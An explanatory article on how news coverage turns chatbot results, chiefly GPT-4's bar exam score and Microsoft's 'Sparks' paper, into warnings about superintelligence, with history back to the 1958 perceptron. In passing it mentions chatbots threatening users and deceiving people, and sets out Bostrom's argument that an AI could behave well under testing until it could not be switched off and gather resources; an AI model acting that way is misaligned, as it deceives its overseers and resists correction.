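# How the news media use chatbot achievements as evidence for warnings about superintelligence

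## From a chatbot's performance to a forecast about superintelligence

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, are built on these models. Journalists have since covered many things the models have done, such as passing a professional exam, writing working software, threatening a user and breaking into a computer network. Some of these stories present the achievement as a sign that machines far more capable than people are coming and may cause a catastrophe or even human extinction.

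The forecasts repeatedly refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Companies and researchers set different thresholds for it, so a claim that AGI has arrived means little without the claimant's definition. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

News sites began covering ChatGPT in earnest about two months after its release, according to CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, a review of the first six months of coverage by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. One headline it collected, "Meet ChatGPT, the scarily intelligent robot who can do your job better than you", was about a product that anyone could try. Another passed on a warning about machines that nobody had built: "AI could kill humans and there might be no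 way to stop it". The subject was still in the news in September 2026, when the American radio programme On the Media, in *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, discussed researchers' warnings that their own technology could kill everyone.

### The perceptron in the press, 1958

Newspapers were using a machine's performance to forecast what later machines would do long before chatbots existed. In July 1958 the US Navy held a press conference about the perceptron, a design for a learning machine by Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo whose work the Navy was funding. The New York Times described the perceptron as the embryo of a computer that the Navy expected to be "able to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* recalls a second story in the same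 paper, published on July 13 under the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself".

At that point Rosenblatt had only a theory and some computer simulations. Rosenblatt (1958) explained the perceptron's design in his laboratory's own magazine. A grid of light sensors connects at random to a set of "association units", and these connect to a response unit that can answer 1 or 0. An association unit gets stronger each time it is active. An experimenter shows the system many squares while forcing the answer 1, then many circles while forcing the answer 0. A new square will tend to activate units that earlier squares have strengthened, so the system usually answers 1. The theory predicted that a perceptron with 100 association units for each answer, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would correctly identify 92 percent of the training figures and 85 percent of new ones. With unlimited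 training, both numbers would settle at 88.7 percent, and more units would raise them.

Rosenblatt had checked predictions of this kind on an IBM 704, a general-purpose computer that worked through the units one after another. He had not yet built the physical machine. He hoped to have a working model within a year, and the first public demonstration came in June 1960. The version he had simulated could not learn alone, because without an experimenter to force the answers, it drifted into giving the same response to everything. He claimed that a perceptron would sort its surroundings into classes with no human training, but he based this on a theorem about a modified design, in which the strengths decay over time, and the simulations of that design were still under way.

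Rosenblatt himself exaggerated before the reporters did. He opens his article by announcing that "we are now about to witness the birth of such a machine", meaning a machine with human qualities. Near the end he imagines automatic translators and a robot passenger for space flights, but adds that such speculation "cannot really be evaluated at this time" and that nobody should expect practical applications soon. The sentence in the Times includes the forecast but omits his caution.

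Three years later Rosenblatt (1961), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, complained that the popular press had shown the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He cited a headline from an Oklahoma newspaper, "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". He blamed scientists' distrust of his programme partly on the coverage and partly on the lack of mathematical rigour in his own early reports. He thought other researchers had also misunderstood the purpose of the perceptron, which he meant mainly as a simplified model of the brain and only secondarily as a device for recognising patterns.

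The perceptron's later history supports neither the believers of 1958 nor those who dismissed the idea entirely. In 1969 the computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of such networks. A perceptron with a single layer can learn only distinctions that a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, can draw, so it cannot learn the rule "one or the other but not both". The public came to realise, as Smithsonian magazine puts it, that the electronic brain was less powerful than a mouse's. But networks with many layers of similar units came back, first for reading handwritten ZIP codes in the late 1980s and then, with graphics processors and text from the internet, for today's systems. Machines that talk and write do descend in part from Rosenblatt's work with squares and circles, but readers could not have learned from that work that such machines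 would take more than sixty years, or what else they would require.

### Five claims in a row

A story that goes from a chatbot's success to a warning about superintelligence relies on five separate claims, most of which usually go unstated:

1. The system did the task, under stated conditions.
2. Success at the task shows a general ability.
3. That ability will keep growing.
4. The growth will reach superintelligence by some date.
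5. A superintelligence would be dangerous.

A demonstration, meaning any publicised instance of an AI system doing something, is direct evidence only that the system did that task. Confirming even this requires checking conditions such as how many attempts the system had, what tools it could use, how much a person helped and who marked the answers. Researchers often use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare systems on equal terms. A benchmark can mislead if the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the text the model learned from, a problem called contamination. The model may then be recalling an answer that it appears to work out, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether it did so.

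Whether a sound result shows a general ability depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. OpenAI's model GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in 2023, but lawyers had designed that exam for people. A law graduate who passes can almost certainly also read a contract, follow a conversation with a client and notice when a question makes no sense, so examiners need not test those things. A machine may have some of these skills without the others, just as a pocket calculator can do long division quickly without being able to do algebra. To show a general ability, a researcher has to test the system on varied and unfamiliar tasks, including the ordinary work that the exam is meant to represent.

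A single result also does not show growth. Establishing a trend takes a series of measurements, made in the same way on successive systems, and extending the trend past the last measurement is extrapolation. Its reliability depends on what has driven the trend. If scores rose because companies spent more on computing each year, the forecast depends partly on the future supply of money, chips and electricity. On a test with a maximum score, results also cannot rise past 100 percent, even if the underlying ability keeps growing.

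To predict a date for superintelligence, a forecaster also needs a way to place superintelligence on the same scale as the measurements. There may be no such scale, because no exam written for human candidates has a mark for "greatly exceeds every human". A steady rise on a benchmark is compatible with superintelligence in three years, in thirty or never, depending on where the forecaster assumes that mark would be.

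That a system would be dangerous is a further claim, about what it would do with its abilities and whether people could stop it. A perfect exam score is no evidence about either. Reports of a system deceiving or threatening people are somewhat relevant, but they describe today's systems rather than the later ones the warning is about.

Confidence falls quickly over a chain of claims like this, as some invented numbers show. If a reader is certain that the system did the task, and gives each of the four remaining claims an 80 percent chance of being true if the ones before it are, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. That is still very high for a claim about the possible end of humanity. The reader's total probability of catastrophe could be higher, since AI might do great harm even if some of the claims are false, for instance without ever becoming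 general. A weak link is therefore a reason to doubt the news story's argument, but it does not prove the conclusion false.

### The argument that came first

The warning about superintelligence began with an argument about machine design, not with anything a chatbot did. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good expected this process, which researchers now call recursive self-improvement, to produce an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

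The conclusion depends on how hard each improvement is. Suppose the first redesign takes two years, and each later one brings an equal gain in half the time of the one before. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, so even an unlimited number of redesigns would fit within four years. If each redesign instead takes 50% longer than the last, because the easy improvements come first or because every new design needs slow physical experiments, progress continues but there is no explosion. Good's definition does not settle which of these cases is right.

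Good opens his paper by stating that "the survival of man" depends on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most of the later worry is about that condition. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. *I. J. Good*, a Boys Who Cried AI website entry on failed AI predictions, lists that forecast as incorrect, though the missed date doesn't affect the reasoning about self-improvement. He expected the machine to come from a better understanding of the human brain or of human thought, and he spent much of the paper on that subject.

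Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the fuller case for danger in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so an extremely capable system could pursue almost any aim, including one its makers would find pointless. Whatever its aim, the system would be more likely to achieve it by staying in operation, keeping the aim unchanged and gathering resources. It could then harm people without hating them, because they were in its way or were made of something it could use. Writing down a goal that captures everything people care about is very hard. Testing might not reveal a bad goal, because a system that understood its position would have reason to behave well until nobody could switch it off. If self-improvement were fast, there would be little time to correct a mistake.

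Each part of this argument is open to dispute. That a capable system *could* have almost any goal doesn't show which goals a given training method tends to produce, and a system with modest or time-limited aims might have little use for extra resources. But these disputes are about goals and control, and a chatbot's achievements do little to settle them. A critic can reject Bostrom's reasoning and still accept that GPT-4 passed an exam, and someone could have accepted his reasoning in 2014, when no machine could have sat one. An impressive feat mainly affects beliefs about how capable AI already is and how soon it might become much more so. A shorter timetable is alarming to someone who already accepts the argument for danger, while someone who doesn't may see the same feat as good news about a useful product.

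### How a story joins the claims together

Readers seldom see the five claims laid out one after another, because the writer of a news story chooses what to put first and what to leave out. Scholars of journalism call the resulting pattern a frame. In the standard definition, from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), a writer frames a subject by selecting parts of it and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. The selection promotes a particular definition of a problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy, though a frame need not do all four of these things. In Entman's example of one that did, American journalists during the Cold War presented civil wars abroad as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels, and recommended American support for the other side.

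Writers can report the same exam result accurately and still frame it in quite different ways. One may describe the problem as loss of human control, the cause as a race between companies and the remedy as a pause in development. Another may describe the problem as cheating by students and the remedy as a new kind of exam. A business reporter may see no problem and write about share prices.

Entman illustrates how wording affects choices with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same option as one in which 400 people would die, 22 percent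 chose it.

Omission matters as much as emphasis in this theory, and much of the early criticism of ChatGPT coverage was about what it left out. Jenna Burrell, of the research institute Data & Society, told CJR that the concentration of money and power in the few people behind the technology had dropped out of the story while reporters focused on whether chatbots were sentient. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, objected that coverage tended to follow what companies said their products would do. Thirty years earlier, Entman had argued that reporters can obey the rules of objectivity, quote an opponent and still pass on the frame of whoever is best at supplying one, because scattered contrary facts do not amount to a rival account. On this view, quoting a sceptical professor in the last paragraph of a story about superintelligence does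 little to change the story's frame.

Entman also argued that the text alone can't show how a story affects readers, because their existing ideas can make a passing remark memorable or keep a headline from having much effect. A researcher who finds a frame in a thousand articles still has to ask readers what they took from the articles.

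## GPT-4 and the bar exam

In January 2023 news outlets began to report ChatGPT's exam grades. On one day TaxProf Blog, a blog for tax law professors, reported that ChatGPT had earned a B or B- on an MBA exam from the Wharton business school. Later that day, its post *ChatGPT Gets C+ Grade On Four Minnesota Law School Exams* (2023) gave the results of a test by four law professors.

Choi, Hickman and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Goes to Law School*, gave ChatGPT the final exams from four courses at the University of Minnesota. One professor pasted in the questions and formatted the answers to look like a student's. The other three graded them blind, mixed in with real students' exams, except in taxation, where every question was multiple choice. ChatGPT passed all four courses with an average of C+. It earned a B in constitutional law (36th of 40 students), a B- in employee benefits (18th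 of 19), a C- in taxation (66th of 67) and a C- in torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence (75th of 75). A student who maintained that average would be placed on academic probation but could still graduate.

ChatGPT wrote clean prose and summarised legal rules accurately, even in technical subjects. It was much worse at spotting which legal issues a set of facts raised, a core skill in law exams. In one constitutional law essay, it clearly identified one of five issues. On tax questions that needed mathematics, it got 8 of 29 right, about as many as it would have got by guessing.

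A news page from the law school, *NBC Nightly News Quotes Paper by Profs. Choi, Hickman, Monahan and Schwarcz* (2023), lists some of the headlines that followed. "ChatGPT bot passes law school exam" and "ChatGPT passes law school exams despite 'mediocre' performance" were both accurate, but the second gave readers a better idea of the result. In *ChatGPT goes to University of Minnesota law school and passes final exams*, the local television station Fox 9 went from the C+ average to the question of whether an improved version might displace some future lawyers.

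### The top 10 percent

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the model passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers, while GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, scored in the bottom 10 percent. OpenAI also listed results on many other exams, but the bar exam received the most attention.

The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test that many American states share. It takes twelve hours over two days. Candidates answer 200 multiple-choice questions, write six essays and complete two "performance tests", in which they draft a document such as a legal memo from a file of facts and legal materials. The multiple-choice part counts for half of the 400 points. Most states that use the exam set the pass mark between 260 and 270.

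*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), first circulated in March 2023, reports a test run by OpenAI's collaborators. They used an official practice exam for the multiple-choice part and the July 2022 questions for the written parts. GPT-4 answered 75.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against 49.2 percent for ChatGPT and an average of 68 percent for human candidates. It did best in contracts, with 88 percent, and scored below the human average in constitutional law and torts.

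For the written parts, the researchers fed GPT-4 one sub-question at a time and lightly reworded the essay questions, because the models gave more detailed answers that way. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, then agreed on a mark for each answer. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the essays, where 4 is generally a pass, and about the same on the performance tests. Its total was 297 points (157 for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the performance tests), compared with 298 in OpenAI's report.

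Pablo Arredondo, who co-wrote the study, had also co-founded Casetext, which had recently launched a legal assistant running on GPT-4. In LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023), he said the model heralded "nothing short of a new age in the practice of law".

Journalists and publicists drew different conclusions from the same score. The ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported only the result. Above the Law's *New GPT-4 Passes All Sections Of The Uniform Bar Exam* (2023) joked about "our future AI overlords" but criticized the exam, adding in the headline, "Maybe This Will Finally Kill The Bar Exam". The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, filed *ChatGPT-4 Aces the Bar Exam* under "When Will They Replace Humans?" *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), from Illinois Tech's press office, made the boldest claim, that the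 result proved an AI program could perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans".

These conclusions were about lawyers and their exam, not human extinction. Later that month, an open letter cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in a long-range warning that called for a pause in AI development.

### One score, several ranks

A year after the headlines, Eric Martínez, an MIT doctoral student with a law degree, published a re-examination of the claim, *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024). He first accepted the score of 298 and asked whose scores OpenAI had compared it with.

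The source of OpenAI's percentile was hard to find because the organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI's report cites score distributions for other exams but not for this one. A footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues mentions a percentile chart "generally available online". The best-known charts come from Illinois, which published them for its own, very similar exam until it adopted the Uniform Bar Exam in July 2019. On the Illinois chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile, so Martínez inferred that OpenAI's figure came from February data of this kind.

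February is a bad month for the comparison. Most people who take the exam then have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam, and repeaters score much lower than first-timers. On the Illinois charts, the middle candidate scored about 264 in February and about 282 in July. Martínez therefore recalculated GPT-4's rank against three other groups, with these results:

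| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

A reader can check the drop with a little arithmetic. Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, which is defined by its mean and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. First-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the written half to match, so he doubled that figure to get an average total of 287.6. He estimated the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate. He does not print the result, but a value of about 35 reproduces his table of ranks.

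GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points above the mean for first-timers. The standard deviation is 35 points, so GPT-4 is about 0.30 standard deviations above the mean, which is the 62nd percentile on a normal curve.

To compare GPT-4 with people who went on to become lawyers, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. That mark is half a standard deviation below the mean, and about 31 of every 100 first-time test-takers score below it. GPT-4 outscored 62 of the 100, including the 31 who failed, so it outscored 31 of the 69 who passed, or about 45 percent. This puts GPT-4 in the lower half of those who passed, although the same score put it in the top tenth of another group.

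Martínez reports the last figure as the 45th percentile in his results but as the 48th in his abstract and discussion. His own table assigns the 48th to a score of 300. The difference doesn't affect his argument, and either figure undercuts a Forbes headline he cites, "GPT-4 Beats 90% of Lawyers Trying to Pass the Bar". People trying to pass the bar are not yet lawyers, and GPT-4 scored below most of those who passed.

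The ranks on the written parts, including the 15th percentile, are rougher estimates. Because Martínez had no data on how successful candidates did on each half, he removed everyone with a written score below 135 and treated the rest as having passed. But a candidate can do badly on one half and still pass by doing well on the other. He concedes that the assumption is implausible, though he expects the errors to be small and to balance out between the two halves.

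It also depends on marks given outside official exam conditions. Official graders get detailed guidelines for each question, train beforehand, practise on 30 essays until they agree on a standard, and don't know whose answers they are marking. Katz and colleagues instead compared GPT-4's answers with sample "good" answers from Maryland, whose examiners describe them as neither average passes nor necessarily perfect. The scores those samples had received are unclear. The two graders also knew that they were marking a machine's answers. They sent blinded samples to other lawyers, who gave equal or higher marks but apparently had no official rubric either.

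Martínez calculates that if the graders were nine points too generous on the written half, GPT-4's score on that half would fall to the 24th percentile of first-time test-takers and below the 5th percentile of those who passed. Its total would still be 289, well above the pass mark. The evidence that GPT-4 passed is therefore strong even if the marking was somewhat lenient, but its percentile rank is much more sensitive to the grading.

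OpenAI's own table gave reason for caution about the essays. GPT-4 ranked far lower on three other exams that involved writing, and did no better on them than GPT-3.5. It ranked at about the 54th percentile on the writing section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, between the 14th and 44th on a school exam in English language, and between the 8th and 22nd on one in English literature. It would be odd for a model that had not improved on these exams to write outstanding legal essays, although legal essays also reward knowledge of the rules.

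Martínez found no such problem with the multiple-choice score. He ran that part 50 times and got 75.6 percent, almost exactly the original result. When he varied the instructions, GPT-4 got 70.9 percent right with a simple request to answer the question and 79.5 percent with sample questions and worked answers included. Those scores rank at the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time test takers on the multiple-choice part, so changing the instructions alone raised GPT-4's rank by 23 percentile points.

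Using ranks at all is also a problem on a pass-or-fail exam. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) reports that Martínez compared the bar exam to a military fitness test. A recruit who must run a mile in seven minutes has little reason to train for six, so recruits' times do not show how fast they could run. Bar candidates likewise gain little from points above the pass mark. Even a true 90th percentile on the bar exam would therefore mean less than one on a law school entrance test, where every extra point helps an applicant.

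Some reporters got the correction wrong too. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* placed GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of first-time test takers, and at the 15th on essays, but those are Martínez's figures for people who passed. Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?* gave 297, the total for the whole exam, as the multiple-choice score. OpenAI declined to comment to Tech Brew and referred Live Science to the appendix of its report, which states that collaborators ran the exam. That statement doesn't explain where the percentile came from.

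### Had GPT-4 already seen the questions?

Even with a corrected percentile, GPT-4's score could be inflated if its training data included the exam questions or answers, a problem known as contamination. The multiple-choice questions came from a practice exam that anyone could buy, and state bars post the essay questions and sample answers on their websites.

*Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, takes the strongest position. It argues that we must assume GPT-4 may have seen all earlier bar questions and their answers, and that OpenAI has not documented whether anyone checked. The second point is mistaken. OpenAI states that it compared its exam materials with the training data and, where they overlapped, also ran the exam without the affected questions and reported the lower of the two scores. Katz and colleagues also write that OpenAI checked each of their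 bar questions and found none in the training data.

That is better evidence than an assumption, but it comes from the company selling the model. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of training smaller models to answer the same multiple-choice questions, points out that nobody outside OpenAI can verify the result. OpenAI published no details of how it built its training data, citing competition and safety. A search for matching text can also miss a question that someone paraphrased in a study guide or discussed on a forum.

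OpenAI's report shows how easily test material gets into training data. During its checks, the company found that it had accidentally included parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, and dropped that benchmark from its results. It had also deliberately included part of the training set from a benchmark of school mathematics problems, which it disclosed next to the score.

Results on newer problems can help separate recall from skill. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on ten recent contests from Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers, and allowed ten attempts at each problem. GPT-4 ranked below the 5th percentile. On a separate set of programming exercises, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems but only 3 of 45 hard ones. One would expect this pattern from a model that recalls familiar material and struggles with new problems, but it would also arise if contest problems were harder for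 GPT-4 than bar questions. The scoring method also lowered the Codeforces rating, because a contest in which the model solved nothing counted as zero. The programming results give a reason to suspect contamination in general, but they don't show that it raised GPT-4's bar exam score.

### From the exam to legal work

Even if GPT-4 had seen none of the questions and everyone agreed on its rank, its score would still only measure success on an exam, and Martínez doubts that the exam is a good measure of legal competence even for people. It covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and its multiple-choice questions do not resemble lawyers' daily work. Human candidates also work from memory, while GPT-4's training on an enormous amount of text in effect made the exam open-book.

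Minnesota's results show that exam scores are related differently for people and machines. Of the law school's 2022 graduates, 99 percent passed the bar at the first attempt, so even students near the bottom of a class there usually pass. ChatGPT also finished near the bottom, but an early version scored 213 when Katz and colleagues gave it the bar exam, far below any state's pass mark. An employer could safely infer from a human student's law school results that the student would pass the bar, but could not infer the same for ChatGPT.

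The performance tests are some evidence that GPT-4 could do more than recite rules. Of the three parts of the exam, they are the closest to a lawyer's work, because candidates have to write something useful from the documents supplied. They are set in fictional states, so candidates must ignore real law that looks relevant and use only the file. Katz and colleagues expected this to be harder for GPT-4 than the essays. It scored 4.2 and 4.1 out of 6, and in one task it correctly concluded that a court could annul a marriage but could not divide the couple's property in another state. The result would be more persuasive if independent graders had marked the answers.

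GPT-4 did less well on other law exams than readers might have expected from the claim that it beat 90 percent of aspiring lawyers. Martínez cites a 2023 study by Andrew Blair-Stanek and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 on law school exams and reported grades from B in tax to C- in criminal law. The tax grade is well above ChatGPT's C- in Minnesota, though different professors set and marked the two exams.

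Errors also carry lighter penalties in an exam than in court. Language models sometimes produce convincing citations to cases that do not exist. In an exam essay, an invented case may lose a student a mark or two, which good answers elsewhere can make up. A lawyer who files one has misled a judge, and sound citations elsewhere do not excuse it. ChatGPT generally invented nothing in the Minnesota exams, but Choi and colleagues had told it not to fabricate cases and, where a question required citations, had given it a list of cases to use.

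Despite their enthusiasm, Katz and colleagues warned that GPT-4 might still invent sources, misread facts or break ethical rules, and recommended that a person check its work. By 2024, according to Tech Brew, lawyers' use of AI had led to some high-profile mistakes. Rob Scott, a lawyer and co-founder of a legal AI company, told the outlet that language models were very good at summaries and outlines but frequently made up their legal conclusions. Alexander reports that Martínez similarly thought AI could speed up research if lawyers confirmed that the cases existed, but was less sure about using it to draft documents or advise clients.

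Opinions like these, even from people who use the tools, are weaker evidence than a controlled trial, in which researchers give lawyers the same assignments with and without AI and compare the quality of the work, the time it took and the errors. Testing models on more exams helps less than such a trial, though it reduces dependence on a single exam. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of legal reasoning, draws on 340 law exams, but it cannot show whether a model can find out what a client has left unsaid, or whether a busy lawyer will notice the model's mistakes. The grades and complaints from 2023 and 2024 are also about models much less capable than those lawyers can use today.

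### Did the correction say anything about progress?

The 2024 finding that GPT-4 had not reached the top 10 percent does not mean that AI was advancing more slowly than the headlines implied, because Martínez changed the comparison group, which moved both models' ranks. Against first-time test-takers, he put GPT-3.5 at the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 62nd. OpenAI had reported a larger jump, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, but both comparisons were based on the same rise in score, from 213 to 298. Martínez called the improvement impressive, perhaps even more so than OpenAI's figures suggested, because GPT-3.5 had started from a lower position than people thought. He also described further progress as seemingly inevitable.

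Percentiles are a poor way to track that progress, because a model whose score rises steadily could seem to improve quickly and then slow down. Many human candidates score near the middle, so a modest gain there moves a model past many of them. In Martínez's table for first-time test takers, a rise from 280 to 310 points moves a model from the 41st percentile to the 74th, while a rise from 340 to 370 moves it only from the 93rd to the 99th.

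Raw scores had already supported one good forecast. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice part. With the best instructions and settings, the model got 50.3 percent right, which was below passing but about twice what guessing would produce. The right answer was among its top two choices 71 percent of the time. Because earlier models had done much worse, Bommarito and Katz predicted that a language model would pass this part within 18 months. GPT-4 did so in less than three months and also passed the written parts.

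That success shows that a trend in scores can support a short extrapolation on the same test, towards a mark that examiners have already defined. It gives much less support to a forecast about superintelligence, because the bar exam has no mark for that.

OpenAI reported more direct evidence about growth in the same document as the bar result. Before GPT-4 had finished training, its researchers predicted how well the model would guess the next piece of text in computer code it had not seen. Their prediction, based on smaller models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing, was highly accurate. They also did well at predicting how many of a set of short programming problems GPT-4 would solve. But they warned that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning task, successively larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

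## The pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk, the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. By August 2026 the letter had 31,810 signatures.

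The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause, and a government moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to pause. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also lists measures that would make sense even if superintelligence never arrives, including new regulators, watermarks for synthetic material and liability for harm that AI causes.

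The pause letter's main factual claim about chatbots is that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". A note cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which contains the exam scores, and a Microsoft paper about the same model. Both had come out the same month as the letter, so other researchers had had little time to check them. OpenAI was selling GPT-4, and Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

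The letter immediately follows this claim with a series of questions. The first two are about propaganda and the automation of jobs. The third is "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?", and the last is about losing control of civilisation. The two sources for the claim describe only what one system could do in 2023.

The signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they could justify confidence that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Their argument does not need a forecast, because even someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely can accept that rule, just as people accept that a drug company must test a medicine that is probably harmless. GPT-4's results were the reason to think the rule should apply from March 2023 rather than from a more capable model.

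### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

The 155-page Microsoft paper, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", argued that GPT-4 was a step towards AGI. Sébastien Bubeck, who led a machine learning group at Microsoft Research, wrote it with colleagues. They had tested the model for several months before its release. A New York Times report, reprinted by Khaleej Times, describes some of their tests. Asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, GPT-4 proposed arranging the eggs in three rows on the book and laying the laptop on top of them. It also wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and a letter in Mahatma Gandhi's voice supporting an electron for president of the United States.

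In an interview for Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck recalled asking GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for making diagrams. The drawing was crude, but it had a horn, a tail and legs in the right places. Bubeck was sure that nobody had posted a TikZ unicorn online, and concluded that GPT-4 understood what a unicorn is. The researchers then deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to restore the unicorn, which it did. This is better evidence of understanding than the first drawing, because GPT-4 had to work out which shapes made up the head. But the researchers chose these few examples themselves, so the examples do not show how often GPT-4 failed.

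Bubeck avoided benchmarks partly because GPT-4 might have seen them in training. It could reproduce an identifying code that Google had hidden in BIG-bench to detect such contamination. He was also cautious about exams designed for people. GPT-4 outscored every human user on a website's mock interview for software engineers at Amazon, but Bubeck said a headline announcing that Amazon could hire GPT-4 would be misleading, because interviewers do not check whether a candidate will remember the previous day's work.

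He also said that GPT-4 could not prove theorems that people didn't already know how to prove, and that it was poor at planning. Bubeck would give it a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which equals 588, and ask it to change one digit to change the total by a given amount. Changing the 3 to a 4, for example, raises the total by 7, but finding this takes some trial and error. GPT-4 tended to pick a digit at random and then defend its mistake. Bubeck worried about how fast AI was improving but said it was not clear that the acceleration would continue.

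Outside experts could not repeat the tests on the same model. Microsoft's researchers had used an early version of GPT-4, before OpenAI trained it further to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted output. Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. If the public version drew a worse unicorn, it could mean either that the paper exaggerated or that the public model was weaker.

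Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that big companies were turning research papers into publicity. He noted that the paper describes its own approach as subjective and informal. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, attacked the definition in a post on the website of Communications of the ACM. He asked whether a calculator could be called an early and incomplete AGI if GPT-4 could. His objection to the word "incomplete" is fair, since almost anything is an incomplete version of something better, but the comparison is less fair given that the tests covered far more kinds of task than a calculator can attempt.

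Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) compared AI's progress to climbing a ladder and reported that, according to Microsoft, GPT-4 was several rungs higher than anyone had thought. The comparison makes the next steps seem obvious, because a ladder has one direction and a top. But GPT-4's abilities were uneven. Bubeck said it could solve Olympiad-level mathematics problems and still make elementary school mistakes when adding two numbers.

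### Warnings that did not need a chatbot

A week after the letter, TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superintelligence for two decades. He had not signed the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He thought that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, which governments would enforce with air strikes on data centres if necessary. The article discusses GPT-4 only briefly, mainly as an example of how little anyone knows about what goes on inside such systems. Its argument for the danger is much like Bostrom's.

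Geoffrey Hinton, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, based his warnings more on what the machines had done. He had not signed the pause letter either. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that he had left Google to speak freely about AI's risks. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, a summary in an AI newsletter, adds that he thought the company had acted responsibly. Some of his worries were about people misusing AI or losing work to it. According to DW, he told the newspaper that fake images and text would leave people unable to "know what is true anymore", and that it was hard to stop bad actors from using the technology.

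Hinton's worry about superintelligence came from an extrapolation. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes him as saying he had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He no longer thought so. He suggested comparing the technology with that of five years earlier: "Take the difference and propagate it forwards." This is an expert's impression rather than a measured trend, but it is still some evidence, because Hinton knew the field well and was abandoning a long-held opinion.

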